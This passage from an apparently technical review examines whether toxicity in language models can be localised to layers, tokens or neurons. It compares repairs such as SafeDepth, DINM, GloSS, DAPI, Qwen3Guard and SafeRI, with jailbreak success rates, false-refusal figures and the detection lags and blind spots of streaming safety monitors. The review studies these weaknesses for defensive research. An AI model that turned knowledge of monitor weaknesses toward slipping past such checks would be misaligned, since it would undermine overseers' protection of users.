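−ln( Σ_successful e^S / Σ_tested e^S )

Suppose Li and Harris tested four changes, all with a score of 0, and one succeeded. The loss is −ln(1/4) ≈ 1.39. If training raises the successful change's score to 2, the loss falls to −ln(7.39/10.39) ≈ 0.34. A second term preserves routes that already give safe and useful answers, including answers to harmless requests. The search happens only during training, so the finished router makes its decisions without searching.

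The search could miss cases where tokens need different treatment at the same layer. If running layer 18 for one token makes the answer safe but running it for another makes the answer unsafe, reversing all the decisions at layer 18 might have no net effect. The layer would then fail the first step, and the search might never test its tokens separately.

A successful reversal may also work through other layers, because the router then makes its later decisions again from the altered hidden states. For example, running layer 18 for one token could cause layer 25 to run as well, and layer 25 could be the one that makes the answer safe.

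### How safe is SafeDepth?

SafeDepth had the lowest rate of unsafe answers among the skipping and compressed models based on Llama, but the original model was safer on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | All layers | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% | 30.21% |
| HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% | 25.25% |
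| JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 34.50% | 21.00% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 1.60% | 2.24% | 0.92% |

On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth probably beats DiffSkip by only one prompt, since the two rates match 29 and 30 unsafe answers out of 96. Its advantage is much clearer on the two other sets of jailbreaks. Those results are also stronger evidence that its safety training generalises, because Li and Harris used WildJailbreak's training prompts in the last stage of training.

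SafeDepth achieved this without increasing false refusals. It wrongly refused 4.0% of XSTest requests, compared with 12.0% for FlexiDepth and 4.4% for the original model. It scored slightly higher than FlexiDepth on school maths (66.6% compared with 65.7%) but lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (58.8% compared with 65.5%). The original model scored higher than both, with 70.4% on maths and 67.0% on MMLU.

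The savings in computation also depend on the request. SafeDepth needed 30% less computation than the original model on school maths, but about 35% more on WildJailbreak because its answers were twice as long on average. Answering a harmful request at length can easily take more computation than refusing in a sentence, even if the model skips some layers. SafeDepth was also less safe than the original model on these prompts.

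A simpler rule, which runs every layer for the prompt and skips layers only during the answer, may be safer. When FlexiDepth followed this rule, without any search for important tokens, its rate of unsafe answers was 9.6% on WildJailbreak and 5.0% on HarmBench. Its false refusal rate on XSTest was 27.6%, which is a serious drawback, although another router might behave differently. In *AVERT*, Zheng and colleagues already run the whole prompt and the first two decoding positions at full depth, because they aim to reduce computation during decoding. They tested answer quality but not safety.

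### Does the router need to choose separately for each token?

The ablations in *SafeDepth* remove three parts of the system, but none of them compares routing each token separately with routing all tokens at a layer the same way.

| Version | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | False refusals, XSTest | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 4.0% | 66.64% |
| Skipped tokens unavailable to later ones | 68.8% | 66.0% | 0.83% |
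| No adapters | 39.2% | 16.4% | 4.02% |
| No safety training | 46.8% | 15.2% | 67.78% |

The last row shows that safety training helps, although the WildJailbreak rates again seem to come from sets of different sizes (96 prompts for SafeDepth and 250 for the other versions). Removing this training removes both steps of the search, so the comparison cannot show whether finding both the layer and the token works better than finding the layer alone.

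A fair test would be to train a second router whose only inputs are the layer number and whether the token belongs to the prompt or the answer. This router could learn to run layer 18 for every prompt token and skip it for every answer token, but it could not treat two prompt tokens differently at the same layer. If it matched SafeDepth's safety with the same amount of compute, choosing separately for each token would be unnecessary for safety.

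The nearest existing comparison measures general ability rather than safety. Luo and colleagues compared DiffSkip with MindSkip, whose router makes one decision per layer for the whole sequence. With eight MLPs skipped, DiffSkip kept 91.3% of the original model's performance and MindSkip kept 47.9%. The two methods also differ in other ways, and DiffSkip kept only 23.2% without its adapters, so the gap may have little to do with deciding separately for each token.

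The search in *SafeDepth* could provide more direct evidence. A layer passes the first step only if applying the same reversal to all prompt tokens there was enough to make the answer safe. Li and Harris could count how often changing a single token at that layer was also enough, and how often the successful tokens for one prompt were at different layers. They show routes for a few individual words, which skip different layers, but caution that these examples do not establish what any single layer causes.

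## Does locating toxicity more finely lead to a better repair?

Even if every toxic token had its own layer, finding that layer would help a safety method only if a more exact location led to a better repair. Dong and colleagues assume that it does when they object to sequence-level localisation, but they may be wrong. The place where a localisation method finds the strongest signal may not be the place where a change works best and does the least damage.

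Researchers can locate toxicity more finely by choosing a layer for each response or token instead of one for the whole model, or by picking out parts smaller than a layer, such as neurons or single weights. Most of the evidence on repairs concerns whole inputs or these smaller parts of the model, so it is only indirect evidence about individual tokens.

### DINM and the random layer

The best-known evidence that location matters comes from DINM, which edits the layer where a safe and an unsafe response differ most. When Wang and colleagues edited a random layer instead, the average safety rate fell from 96.55% to 67.88% on Mistral-7B and from 88.59% to 80.26% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They also tried three specific layers of Mistral's 32.

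| Layer edited in Mistral-7B | Average safety rate |
|---|---|
| None, with DINM's added sentence in the prompt | 71.64% |
| 1 | 67.88% |
| 15 | 76.73% |
| 31 | 77.57% |
| 32 (DINM's choice) | 96.55% |

On Mistral, the result for layer 1 is identical to the "random layer" result on every measure, so the random comparison was probably a single run at layer 1. That makes it a weak baseline, since editing layer 1 was worse than not editing at all. DINM's advantage is 29 points over editing layer 1, but 19 to 20 points over editing layers 15 and 31.

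Wang and colleagues conclude that an edit works better the closer it is to the toxic layer. But moving the edit from layer 15 to layer 31 gained less than a point, and moving it one layer further gained 19. This jump suggests that the last layer has some other advantage. Its output goes almost directly to the output head, so a small change there can alter the model's words without passing through other layers. The training settings may also have favoured it. Wang and colleagues list one learning rate for Mistral, a fiftieth of the rate for LLaMA2, and each edit takes only ten training steps. If they chose that rate for layer 32, the edits at layers 15 and 31 may have been too weak, which would explain why those edits improved on the added sentence by only five or six points.

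The experiment also doesn't test whether the choice of layer should depend on the response. On Mistral, DINM's rule chose layer 32 for all 1,350 test items, which is the same as always editing the last layer. On LLaMA2, it chose layer 29 for 1,147 items, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21. Always editing layer 29 would have given the same choice 85% of the time, but Wang and colleagues do not report a comparison between DINM's rule and that fixed choice.

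On LLaMA2, the random-layer edit did as well as DINM on new questions inside the attack prompt used for the edit (96.52% compared with 96.55%). It did much worse on unfamiliar attack prompts, with rates of 58% to 60% compared with about 77% for DINM. The choice of layer therefore seems to affect how well an edit generalises, but so do details unrelated to location. Padding the training texts on the left instead of the right lowered the average of the four generalisation rates by 8.4 points, while editing a random layer lowered it by 10.8.

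### Tracing a fact and editing it

A stronger test would locate each piece of information, edit several layers, and check whether the edits work best at that location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) did this for facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact with causal tracing. The model first processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Researchers then add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.001. Finally, they run the noisy prompt again but restore part of the model's original internal state at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

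tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring the state around layer 6 raised the probability to 0.300, the effect there would be 0.299/0.922, or about 0.32. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and kept the largest effect across tokens.

They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the second MLP matrix of one layer, to make the model give a false answer. They edited 652 facts at each of nine layers. An edit's rewrite score is the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase:

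rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and how easily the fact could be changed there was slightly negative, at −0.13. It should have been positive if tracing showed where to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

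One weakness of this result is that ROME almost always succeeded. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same when they tested whether an edit carried over to paraphrases, where scores had more room to vary. The layer alone explained 27.9% of the variation in paraphrase scores, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%.

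Replacing a fact may also be a poor comparison for detoxification, which aims to remove something. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other tasks, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the correct answer. With ROME, the choice of layer explained 85.7% of the variation in erasure, and adding the tracing results raised this to 85.8%. Across all combinations of task and editing method, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, on a task where the model had to produce the correct answer from a noisy prompt like those used in tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

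This directly challenges choosing a layer for each input. The layer mattered a great deal, but the same layers worked well for most facts, including those that seemed to be stored elsewhere. Tracing was more useful for choosing a token. It had highlighted the last token of the subject, "Needle" in this example, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than others. A method might therefore benefit from knowing which token to act on without needing a different layer for each token.

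These results cover short English statements with one correct answer, in two fairly old models. They show that the premise can fail, but it may still hold for toxicity, which has no single correct answer to replace and may be spread more widely.

### Changing a property where it is not stored

A model can store a fact in one layer and be corrected at another because its layers add to a running total. Suppose layers 5 to 9 each add 1 to the score of "Seattle" and nothing adds to the score of "Paris". If these are the only two candidates, "Seattle" has a probability of 99%. If an edit then makes layer 20 add 8 to the score of "Paris", "Paris" leads by 3 and has a probability of 95%, although layers 5 to 9 still add what they did before.

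Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME's edits override stored facts in this way, and that many layers could store a fact although only some happen to do so. They add that this would be surprising, because swapping a model's layers badly damages it, so the layers above must depend on where information enters. They leave the explanation open.

DINM's edits may also override toxic content more than they remove it. Wang and colleagues compared the edited weights with a direction that a probe had learned from toxic comments. The similarity fell by only 2.72%, even though the edit raised Mistral's safety rate to over 95%. They contrast DINM with ordinary safety training, which left the similarity almost unchanged but altered the signals entering these weights. DINM was bound to leave those signals unaltered, because it changes only the weights that receive them and nothing earlier in the model.

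The edited models' mistakes are also consistent with an override that suppresses toxic content without removing it. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, they usually apologised and said they had no opinions or biases. An edit that only removed toxic content should not affect that answer. An override could still make a model safer, but the harmful content might reappear if a new attack prompt disabled the override.

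### Random edits in GPT-2 XL

*On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* applies causal tracing to toxicity, using about 1,298 prompts that usually lead GPT-2 XL to write toxic text. For each prompt, the study added noise to the phrase that a classifier rated most toxic, then measured which layers restored the first word of the toxic continuation. For most prompts, the first six of the model's 48 layers had the largest effect.

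The study then used MEMIT, a version of ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, to make the model answer these prompts with a fixed refusal.

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.2 |
| Several, chosen by tracing | 53.42% | 105.6 |
| Several, random, from the first 15 | 37.37% | 133.0 |
| Several, random, from the whole model | 28.61% | 106.1 |

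The study's main editing result, the fall to 28.61%, therefore came from editing random layers rather than the early layers that tracing had identified. Editing random layers also worked better when the edit aimed at the first word of a harmless continuation instead of a refusal (45.78% compared with 57.4%).

The random edit looks no more harmful than the traced one on perplexity, but perplexity here measures how well the model predicts the prompts, not whether the text it generates makes sense. In one example after a random edit, the model wrote about "provocative prompts that were provocative prompts", repeating words from its trained refusal. Such text isn't toxic, but it doesn't show a successful repair. On 100 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 gave the random edit a quality score of 2.73, compared with 3.29 for the traced edit. The study mentions averaging over five random draws only for single-layer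 edits, so the 28.61% may also depend on one favourable set of layers.

Tracing was more useful for deletion, which lowers the probability of the toxic response's first word without teaching the model a replacement. On the same 100 prompts, deletion in traced layers left 22.25% of continuations toxic, compared with 19.41% for random layers among the first 15, but perplexity was lower (102 compared with 126) and coherence was slightly higher. Accurate localisation may therefore do more to limit the damage from a repair than to increase its effect. This evidence comes from one old model and a small sample, and each repair was tested on the prompts it was meant to fix.

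This benefit does not contradict Hase and colleagues' results. They tested whether tracing each fact separately helps to choose the layer for that fact, whereas the GPT-2 XL study combined the traces of all its prompts and used the same early layers throughout. Tracing could be a reasonable way to find layers that work well on average without helping to choose between them for each input.

### Do different datasets lead to the same region?

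Finer localisation can also fail if the result depends on the examples used to find it. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four methods for finding a "safety region", the part of a model responsible for safe behaviour. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and compared the regions it found.

They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of parts found in all the regions divided by the number found in at least one. Suppose three datasets select neurons {1, 2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Only neurons 3 and 4 are in all three regions, and six neurons are in at least one, so the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. The IoU of the first two regions is 3/5, or 0.6. Adding a dataset can never raise the score, so an IoU over ten datasets is a strict test.

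A safety region may also include parts the model needs to understand any request. Li and colleagues therefore applied each method to ordinary questions, removed from the safety regions the parts it found, and measured the overlap again.

| Method | What it selects | IoU over ten datasets | IoU after removing general-purpose parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP scores | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
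| Wanda scores | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons (rows or columns of weights) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in small add-on matrices used for fine-tuning | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | A block of consecutive layers | Not found | Not found |

SNIP and Wanda are two scoring rules from the same work, and Li and colleagues count them as one method. The ranges cover several models and, for these two rules, several region sizes.

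Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region that is independent of the dataset. But the regions overlap much more than they would by chance. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, SNIP's top 1% of weights had an IoU of 0.29, so all ten regions shared at least 29% of their weights. Ten random selections of 1% would share almost none. There seems to be a shared core, but some of its weights also matter for ordinary questions. Removing the 2% of weights most important for ordinary questions lowered the IoU to 0.18.

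The layer-level result is the most relevant to the toxic layer. SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first, which finds the approximate location of the block of safety layers, gave consistent results. This stage compares the hidden states of harmful and ordinary requests at each layer to find where they begin to separate. They did so in much the same middle layers for all ten datasets. The second stage looks for the block's exact upper edge by scaling the weights of more and more layers and counting how many harmless requests the model refuses. The edge should be where refusals peak. With three sets of harmless requests, Llama 2 had peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and Llama 3 at 13, 16 and 28. Li and colleagues also could not reproduce the original refusal counts, so some of the inconsistency may come from differences in how refusals were judged.

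Some of the differences between regions reflect the kind of harm. When Li and colleagues used a separate dataset for each category, such as drugs or cybercrime, datasets with more similar meanings tended to give more similar regions. The correlation between similarity and overlap was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron. A weight-level repair based on drug requests might therefore miss weights that matter for cybercrime. DINM's results suggest this is not inevitable, since editing a model with an example from one category protected it against the others.

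An unstable region could still be a good place for a repair. If many sets of weights can produce a refusal, two datasets might lead to different sets that work equally well. Li and colleagues measured only where the regions were, not how well repairs in them worked. They note that earlier studies had conflicting results. Two found that freezing the safety region during later training preserved a model's safety, but another found that freezing it did not protect against harmful fine-tuning.

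### Neurons and the output head

A layer contains thousands of neurons, so a method that selects neurons is much finer than DINM. *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025) argues that single neurons are too fine a unit for toxicity. It tests how well single neurons and whole layers distinguish toxic from non-toxic text in four models, using AUROC, where 50% is guessing. On English comments, neurons averaged 54.66% and layers 63.32%. For Chinese models on Chinese posts, neurons averaged 56.89% and layers 60.97%.

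A classifier that reads a whole layer has far more information than a single neuron provides, so it should detect toxicity better. The results suggest that information about toxicity is spread over many neurons, but they are weaker evidence that neurons are unstable. Shaik and colleagues support the instability claim by showing that 18.6% of Llama-3.1's neurons exceed an AUROC of 50% and only 7.1% exceed 55%. This shows that few neurons are good indicators of toxicity, but to show instability, the researchers would need to test whether neurons that indicate toxicity in some texts fail to do so in others.

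A neuron that responds to toxic text may also help the model recognise it, in which case switching the neuron off could do damage without addressing how the model chooses toxic words. Shaik and colleagues therefore place their repair, EigenShift, in the output head. They split the head's weight matrix into a sum of separate directions, so that the scores it gives to all the words are

scores = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · h) u_i

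where h is the last hidden state, v_i is a direction in it, u_i lists how much that direction favours each word, and σ_i is its strength. They find the directions that are more active just before toxic words than before other words, and multiply their strengths by a factor α below 1.

Suppose a direction has a strength of 4, its activity v_i · h is 3, and its value in u_i for "idiot" is 0.2. It then adds 4 × 3 × 0.2 = 2.4 to the score of "idiot". Setting α = 0.5 halves this to 1.2. If nothing else changes, the odds of "idiot" against another word fall by 70%.

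The table compares EigenShift with Aura, which weakens neurons according to how well they detect toxicity. Each cell gives the share of toxic text and the perplexity on Wikipedia.

| Model | No repair | Aura | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 11.1%, 6.2 | 3.6%, 19.3 | 4.7%, 9.8 |
| Mistral | 9.9%, 6.3 | 6.8%, 8.3 | 4.7%, 9.9 |
| MPT | 11.1%, 6.8 | 2.8%, 7.7 | 2.3%, 6.9 |
| Falcon | 9.7%, 9.0 | 2.9%, 10.3 | 3.2%, 9.3 |
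| GPT-2 XL | 8.8%, 22.1 | 8.1%, 20.6 | 8.0%, 22.0 |

MPT was the only model for which EigenShift was better on both toxicity and perplexity. For the other models, one method left less toxic text and the other had lower perplexity. Switching the selected neurons off completely was clearly worse than either method. It removed all toxic text from LLaMA-2 but raised perplexity to about 43,500, which means the model no longer wrote usable language.

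Aura and EigenShift differ in both what they change and how they change it, so Shaik and colleagues did not isolate the effect of locating toxicity more or less finely. But EigenShift shows that a repair can reduce toxicity without choosing a layer for a model, a response or a token. It uses the same weakened directions at every step, and they affect a token only as much as its hidden state activates them.

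### One repair for every layer

Duan and colleagues also found that very small parts make poor targets. The second MLP matrix contains one vector per neuron, and the layer adds these vectors to the hidden state in varying amounts. In GPT-2 Medium, they changed how strongly the model used the vectors most similar to a toxic direction. Amplifying them tenfold made the output much more toxic, but suppressing them lowered the toxicity score by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing more vectors did not reliably help, and toxicity sometimes rose again.

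These vectors pass one causal test but fail another. Amplifying them can produce toxicity, but the model does not depend on them, because the remaining vectors can still add up to a toxic direction. A researcher who had only amplified them might have thought they were the right place for a repair.

GloSS, the repair that Duan and colleagues developed in response, targets directions instead of neurons and applies the same change to all layers. It has four steps:

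1. It collects candidate directions from every layer by comparing toxic and non-toxic sentences.
2. It ranks the candidates from all layers together and keeps the most toxic ones.
3. It combines these into a small set of shared directions.
4. It removes the shared directions from the second MLP matrix of every layer.

For one shared direction d of length 1, the last step replaces each vector v in the matrix with

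v′ = v − (v · d) d

If v is (5, 0) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then v · d is 3 and v′ is (3.2, −2.4). Because v′ is perpendicular to d, the layer's MLP can no longer add anything along d, whichever neurons are active. The layer can still do so through attention, which GloSS leaves unchanged.

ProFS, the earlier method from Uppaal and colleagues, removes a different set of directions from each layer, so it distinguishes between layers more than GloSS does. Yet Duan and colleagues report that GloSS left less toxicity than ProFS in several models while preserving the models' general abilities.

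However, GloSS also filters out candidate directions that do not seem toxic, such as those for ordinary words or punctuation. Removing those directions from the model could do harm without reducing toxicity, so the filtering could account for the improvement. A fairer comparison would filter ProFS's directions in the same way but still remove each remaining direction only from the layer it came from. If that version matched GloSS, the benefit would come from choosing better directions rather than from ignoring depth.

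## Can a safety method act on single tokens without locating a layer for each?

Dong and colleagues' objection to sequence-level localisation combines two independent choices, when to act and where to act. A method can act once per response or at every token. It can act at one layer, at several, or outside the model, as when a second model reads the text and halts it. DSCD and SafeDepth choose layers token by token, but a method can also decide at every token whether to act and always act in the same place.

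### What a decision at every token gains and costs

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a short note about a delayed report, and the assistant writes "The report is late because Sam is a complete idiot". A hypothetical monitor estimates the risk that the response is abusive after each word, which we treat as one token.

| Latest token | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| "The" to "because" (five tokens) | 0.05 each |
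| "Sam" | 0.10 |
| "is" | 0.15 |
| "a" | 0.20 |
| "complete" | 0.60 |
| "idiot" | 0.95 |

A whole-response method that averages these estimates gets about 0.23 and lets the insult through. A classifier run on the finished sentence would probably catch it, but only after the last word. The service must either hold back every response until it is complete or let users see the insult before the classifier can flag it.

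A method that reacts as soon as the estimated risk passes 0.5 would react at "complete", before the insult. But the assistant might have written "a complete beginner" instead. The first nine tokens are the same in both sentences, so the model's hidden states are too, and the model then picks the last word at random from its predictions. No monitor can tell the two sentences apart before that word is picked. If the method waits for a second high estimate, it leaves the harmless sentence alone, but "idiot" is already in the text and has to be removed.

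False alarms also add up over a long response. If a monitor wrongly reacts to 0.1% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent, it interrupts 18% of harmless 200-token responses:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Requiring two errors in a row would reduce this to about 0.02% if errors on neighbouring tokens were independent. The actual reduction is smaller because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so a monitor that is wrong about one is often wrong about the next.

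How fluent the output stays depends on how the method intervenes. If it makes insults less likely, a sentence that starts "Sam is a complete" may end with "beginner". If it switches to a refusal mid-sentence, the user may get "Sam is a complete I cannot continue with this".

### A new vector for each token, always in the last layer

Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, steer GPT-2 away from toxic wording by changing only the hidden state after the last layer. They first trained a linear classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussions. Its weights supply one probe vector for each of five categories: insults, identity-based hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic comments. At every generation step, DAPI then does the following:

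1. It averages the last layer's hidden states, taken just before the MLP, over all tokens so far, and finds the probe vector w that points most nearly the same way.
2. If even that vector has a negative cosine similarity with the average, DAPI leaves the prediction alone.
3. Otherwise it subtracts the vector from the final hidden state of the last token, h′ = h − αw.

The strength α depends on how far a trial subtraction moves the model's prediction, and its average was 16.8. Comparing the predictions with and without the subtraction requires only the output head, so the model still runs once per token.

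The output head scores each word by taking the dot product of h with a vector u for that word. Ignoring a final rescaling, subtracting αw from h lowers the score by α(u · w). If u · w is 0.2 for "idiot" and 0 for "beginner", an α of 16.8 lowers the score of "idiot" by 3.36 and divides its odds relative to "beginner" by about 29. DAPI can do this without information about which layer made the insult likely.

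The main test used 1,199 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic text from language models. GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, continued the openings, and the Perspective API scored the continuations.

| Method | Toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.415 | 18.77 |
| One vector for all toxicity, fixed strength | 0.224 | 20.11 |
| DAPI | 0.089 | 18.78 |
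| DAPI without the rule for negative similarity | 0.145 | 21.90 |

DAPI lowered toxicity by 78.52% and raised perplexity by only 0.052%. The last row suggests that perplexity hardly changed because DAPI leaves most Wikipedia text alone. The perplexity score is therefore little evidence of how well the model writes when DAPI intervenes. Human ratings are better evidence. Four language-processing experts compared continuations of 100 toxic prompts and rated DAPI's just as natural as the unmodified model's. The text became slightly less varied, with the share of distinct words falling from 0.828 to 0.804.

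More than half of the improvement over the single vector came from matching the vector to the kind of toxicity. With several vectors at a fixed strength, toxicity fell from 0.313 to 0.148 on prompts about threats, but only from 0.236 to 0.213 on obscene prompts. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained 8,449 obscene comments but only 478 threats, so a single vector mostly captured obscenity.

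Toxicity was 0.356 with the subtraction at layer 1, 0.309 at layer 12 and 0.164 at layer 24, compared with 0.089 at the last layer. This comparison is biased towards the last layer, because the probe vectors came from its hidden states and may not fit those of other layers.

DAPI selects a vector at every step, but it bases the selection on an average over all the tokens so far. In a text of 20 tokens, the newest one contributes a twentieth of that average, so the selection can lag behind a sudden insult. Cho and colleagues tested DAPI only on GPT-2 models, so the results may not carry over to current chat models.

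### A second model that reads along

Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025) needs no access to the layers of the model it monitors. Its streaming version is a separate language model that reads an answer as it appears and labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe, using a classifier on its own last layer.

Training such a guard requires labels for single tokens, but safety datasets usually label whole responses. To find where an unsafe response first becomes unsafe, the Qwen team cut it off after each token and had several language models continue from there. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses then judged the completed versions. If it judged at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut became a candidate for the first unsafe token.

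In the example, suppose 9 of 20 continuations are abusive after "Sam is a", and 17 of 20 after "Sam is a complete". The second figure is exactly 85%, so "complete" is a candidate. But the models might have written abuse after almost any word, so a larger model also judges only the text up to that token. "Sam is a complete" is not yet abusive, so "complete" is rejected and "idiot" becomes the first unsafe token. That token and every later one receive the response's label. A guard trained this way learns to recognise text that has already become unsafe, so it will tend to react to an insult after the model has written it.

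To limit false alarms, the guard flags a response only after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row. The streaming version with 8 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 81.1 on seven English test sets, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete responses. Both averages are somewhat inflated because "controversial" counts as either safe or unsafe on each test set, whichever gives the better score. On XSTest, whose harmless requests sound dangerous, the streaming version scored 88.9 and the complete-response version scored 93.7. None of these scores measures false alarms separately.

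The Qwen team measured detection delay on 813 responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. In nearly 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. The test used sentences rather than tokens because annotators often disagree about which token is the first unsafe one, so the target of any token-level method may not be well defined. On 569 responses that included the model's written reasoning, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

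A streaming guard processes each token once, so it uses less computation than a guard that reprocesses the text from the start at every check. If a 320-token response is checked every 32 tokens, the restarting guard processes 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens, while the streaming guard processes 320. The streaming guard is still an extra model, and one with 4 billion parameters roughly doubles the computation per token for a main model of the same size.

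Detection doesn't repair a response, so Qwen combined the guard with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens, returns to an earlier point when the guard flags a problem, and tries again up to five times. With Qwen3-4B, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7% and the quality rating also rose, while users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. When the model reasoned in writing first, the share of safe responses rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, and the wait was 101 tokens.

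### An adapter that switches on for the next token

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests separating when to intervene from where to intervene, in models that handle images as well as text. At each step, a linear classifier reads the last token's hidden state after the final layer and estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If this exceeds 0.8, SafeRI switches on an adapter, a small trained addition to the weights of five middle layers. The adapter stays on for eight tokens, and the count restarts whenever the estimate exceeds 0.8 again. The timing can therefore vary between responses, while the adapter always acts on the same five layers.

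The model computes its next-token prediction from a hidden state before the classifier has finished reading that state, so the adapter can affect only the token after the predicted one. In the example, the state at "complete" produces the prediction of "idiot", so an alarm at "complete" comes one step too late. SafeRI would have to intervene at "a", when even the hypothetical monitor's estimate was only 0.20.

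To train the adapter, Ma and colleagues cut unsafe answers off just before the first clearly risky token. A stronger model then added a short redirection and a safe continuation, and the adapter learned to produce both. They acknowledge that exactly where to cut is partly a matter of judgement. Cutting too early causes unnecessary interventions, while cutting too late lets unsafe text through.

They also compared SafeRI with a version that keeps the same adapter on all the time. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

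| | Average safety | XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86.56 | 90.50 | 67.85 |
| Adapter on after an alarm | 88.88 | 90.50 | 67.64 |
| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 81.33 | 60.44 |

SafeRI kept most of the safety gain and avoided nearly all of the loss in general ability. Since both versions use the same adapter in the same layers, the difference comes from timing. The choice of layers mattered much less. An adapter in either the middle five or the last five layers raised average safety by 2.32 points, and one in the first five raised it by 1.71.

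However, the adapter was trained to take over from a risky beginning, not to stay on from the first token. A fairer alternative would read the prompt once and then keep the adapter on or off for the whole answer. This might work nearly as well, because Ma and colleagues trace most alarms in their safety tests to requests that were harmful from the start. But some alarms followed a change during the answer, and a single decision at the prompt would miss those.

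False alarms remain a problem. The classifier was tested on safe and unsafe answers to the same XSTest prompts. It detected 92.0% of the unsafe answers, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct. If there were equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, about 12 in 100 safe answers would set off an alarm. These are difficult cases, so the rate in ordinary conversation should be lower. On two safety benchmarks, between 3.87% and 7.95% of first alarms occurred in harmless contexts, but those benchmarks consist largely of risky requests, so they are also a poor guide to ordinary use.

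SafeRI's settings seem to need careful tuning. When the adapter stayed on for 12 tokens instead of 8, average safety fell to 86.54, about the same as the unmodified model's. Ma and colleagues chose the threshold and the number of tokens using some of the benchmarks in the main results, so those results are probably slightly optimistic.

In a small speed test with 20 harmful prompts, SafeRI took 8.9 seconds per response, compared with 7.5 for the unmodified model. Based on the reported speeds, it wrote about 183 tokens per response instead of 246, so each token took noticeably longer. SafeRI also gave little protection against PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting a request. Within ten attempts, PAIR succeeded 25.3% of the time against the unmodified model and 24.1% against SafeRI.

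### Several layers at once

A method can also avoid choosing a single layer by combining several. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, read all the layers to decide whether a prompt is harmful. At each layer ℓ, they find the direction v_ℓ that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, and measure how closely the hidden state of the last prompt token follows it:

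p_ℓ = cos(h_ℓ, v_ℓ)

This value tends to rise steadily from layer to layer for harmful prompts, while for harmless ones it stays near zero or fluctuates. The HERALD detector describes the curve with seven numbers, including its final value, how consistently it rises and the first layer where it passes a threshold. A very small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the prompt is harmful.

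Suppose one prompt has the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over five layers, and another has 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.4. A detector that reads only the last layer cannot distinguish them, because both end at 0.4. HERALD can, because the first prompt's values rise at all four steps and the second's at only two.

With OLMo2-7B, HERALD averaged an F1 of 89.3 over eight test sets, compared with 88.5 for the best single layer and 87.8 for the last layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt elsewhere report a 1.8-point lead over the best single layer, but that figure compares HERALD's average over eight sets with the single layer's average over seven. On the same seven sets, the lead is 1.0 point. HERALD's lead was largest on WildJailbreak, at 98.4 compared with 96.5.

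The HERALD paper attributes the result on jailbreaks to such prompts revealing their intent gradually. But HERALD follows a single token through the layers, and a gradual change across the text is not the same as a gradual change across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve for jailbreaks also passed the threshold earliest, at layer 7 on average, compared with layer 14 for direct harmful requests and 19 for social stereotypes. The classifier may partly recognise the unusual style of jailbreaks, since its training data and WildJailbreak share a source. On the jailbreaks that least resembled the training data, its F1 with OLMo2-7B fell to 95.7.

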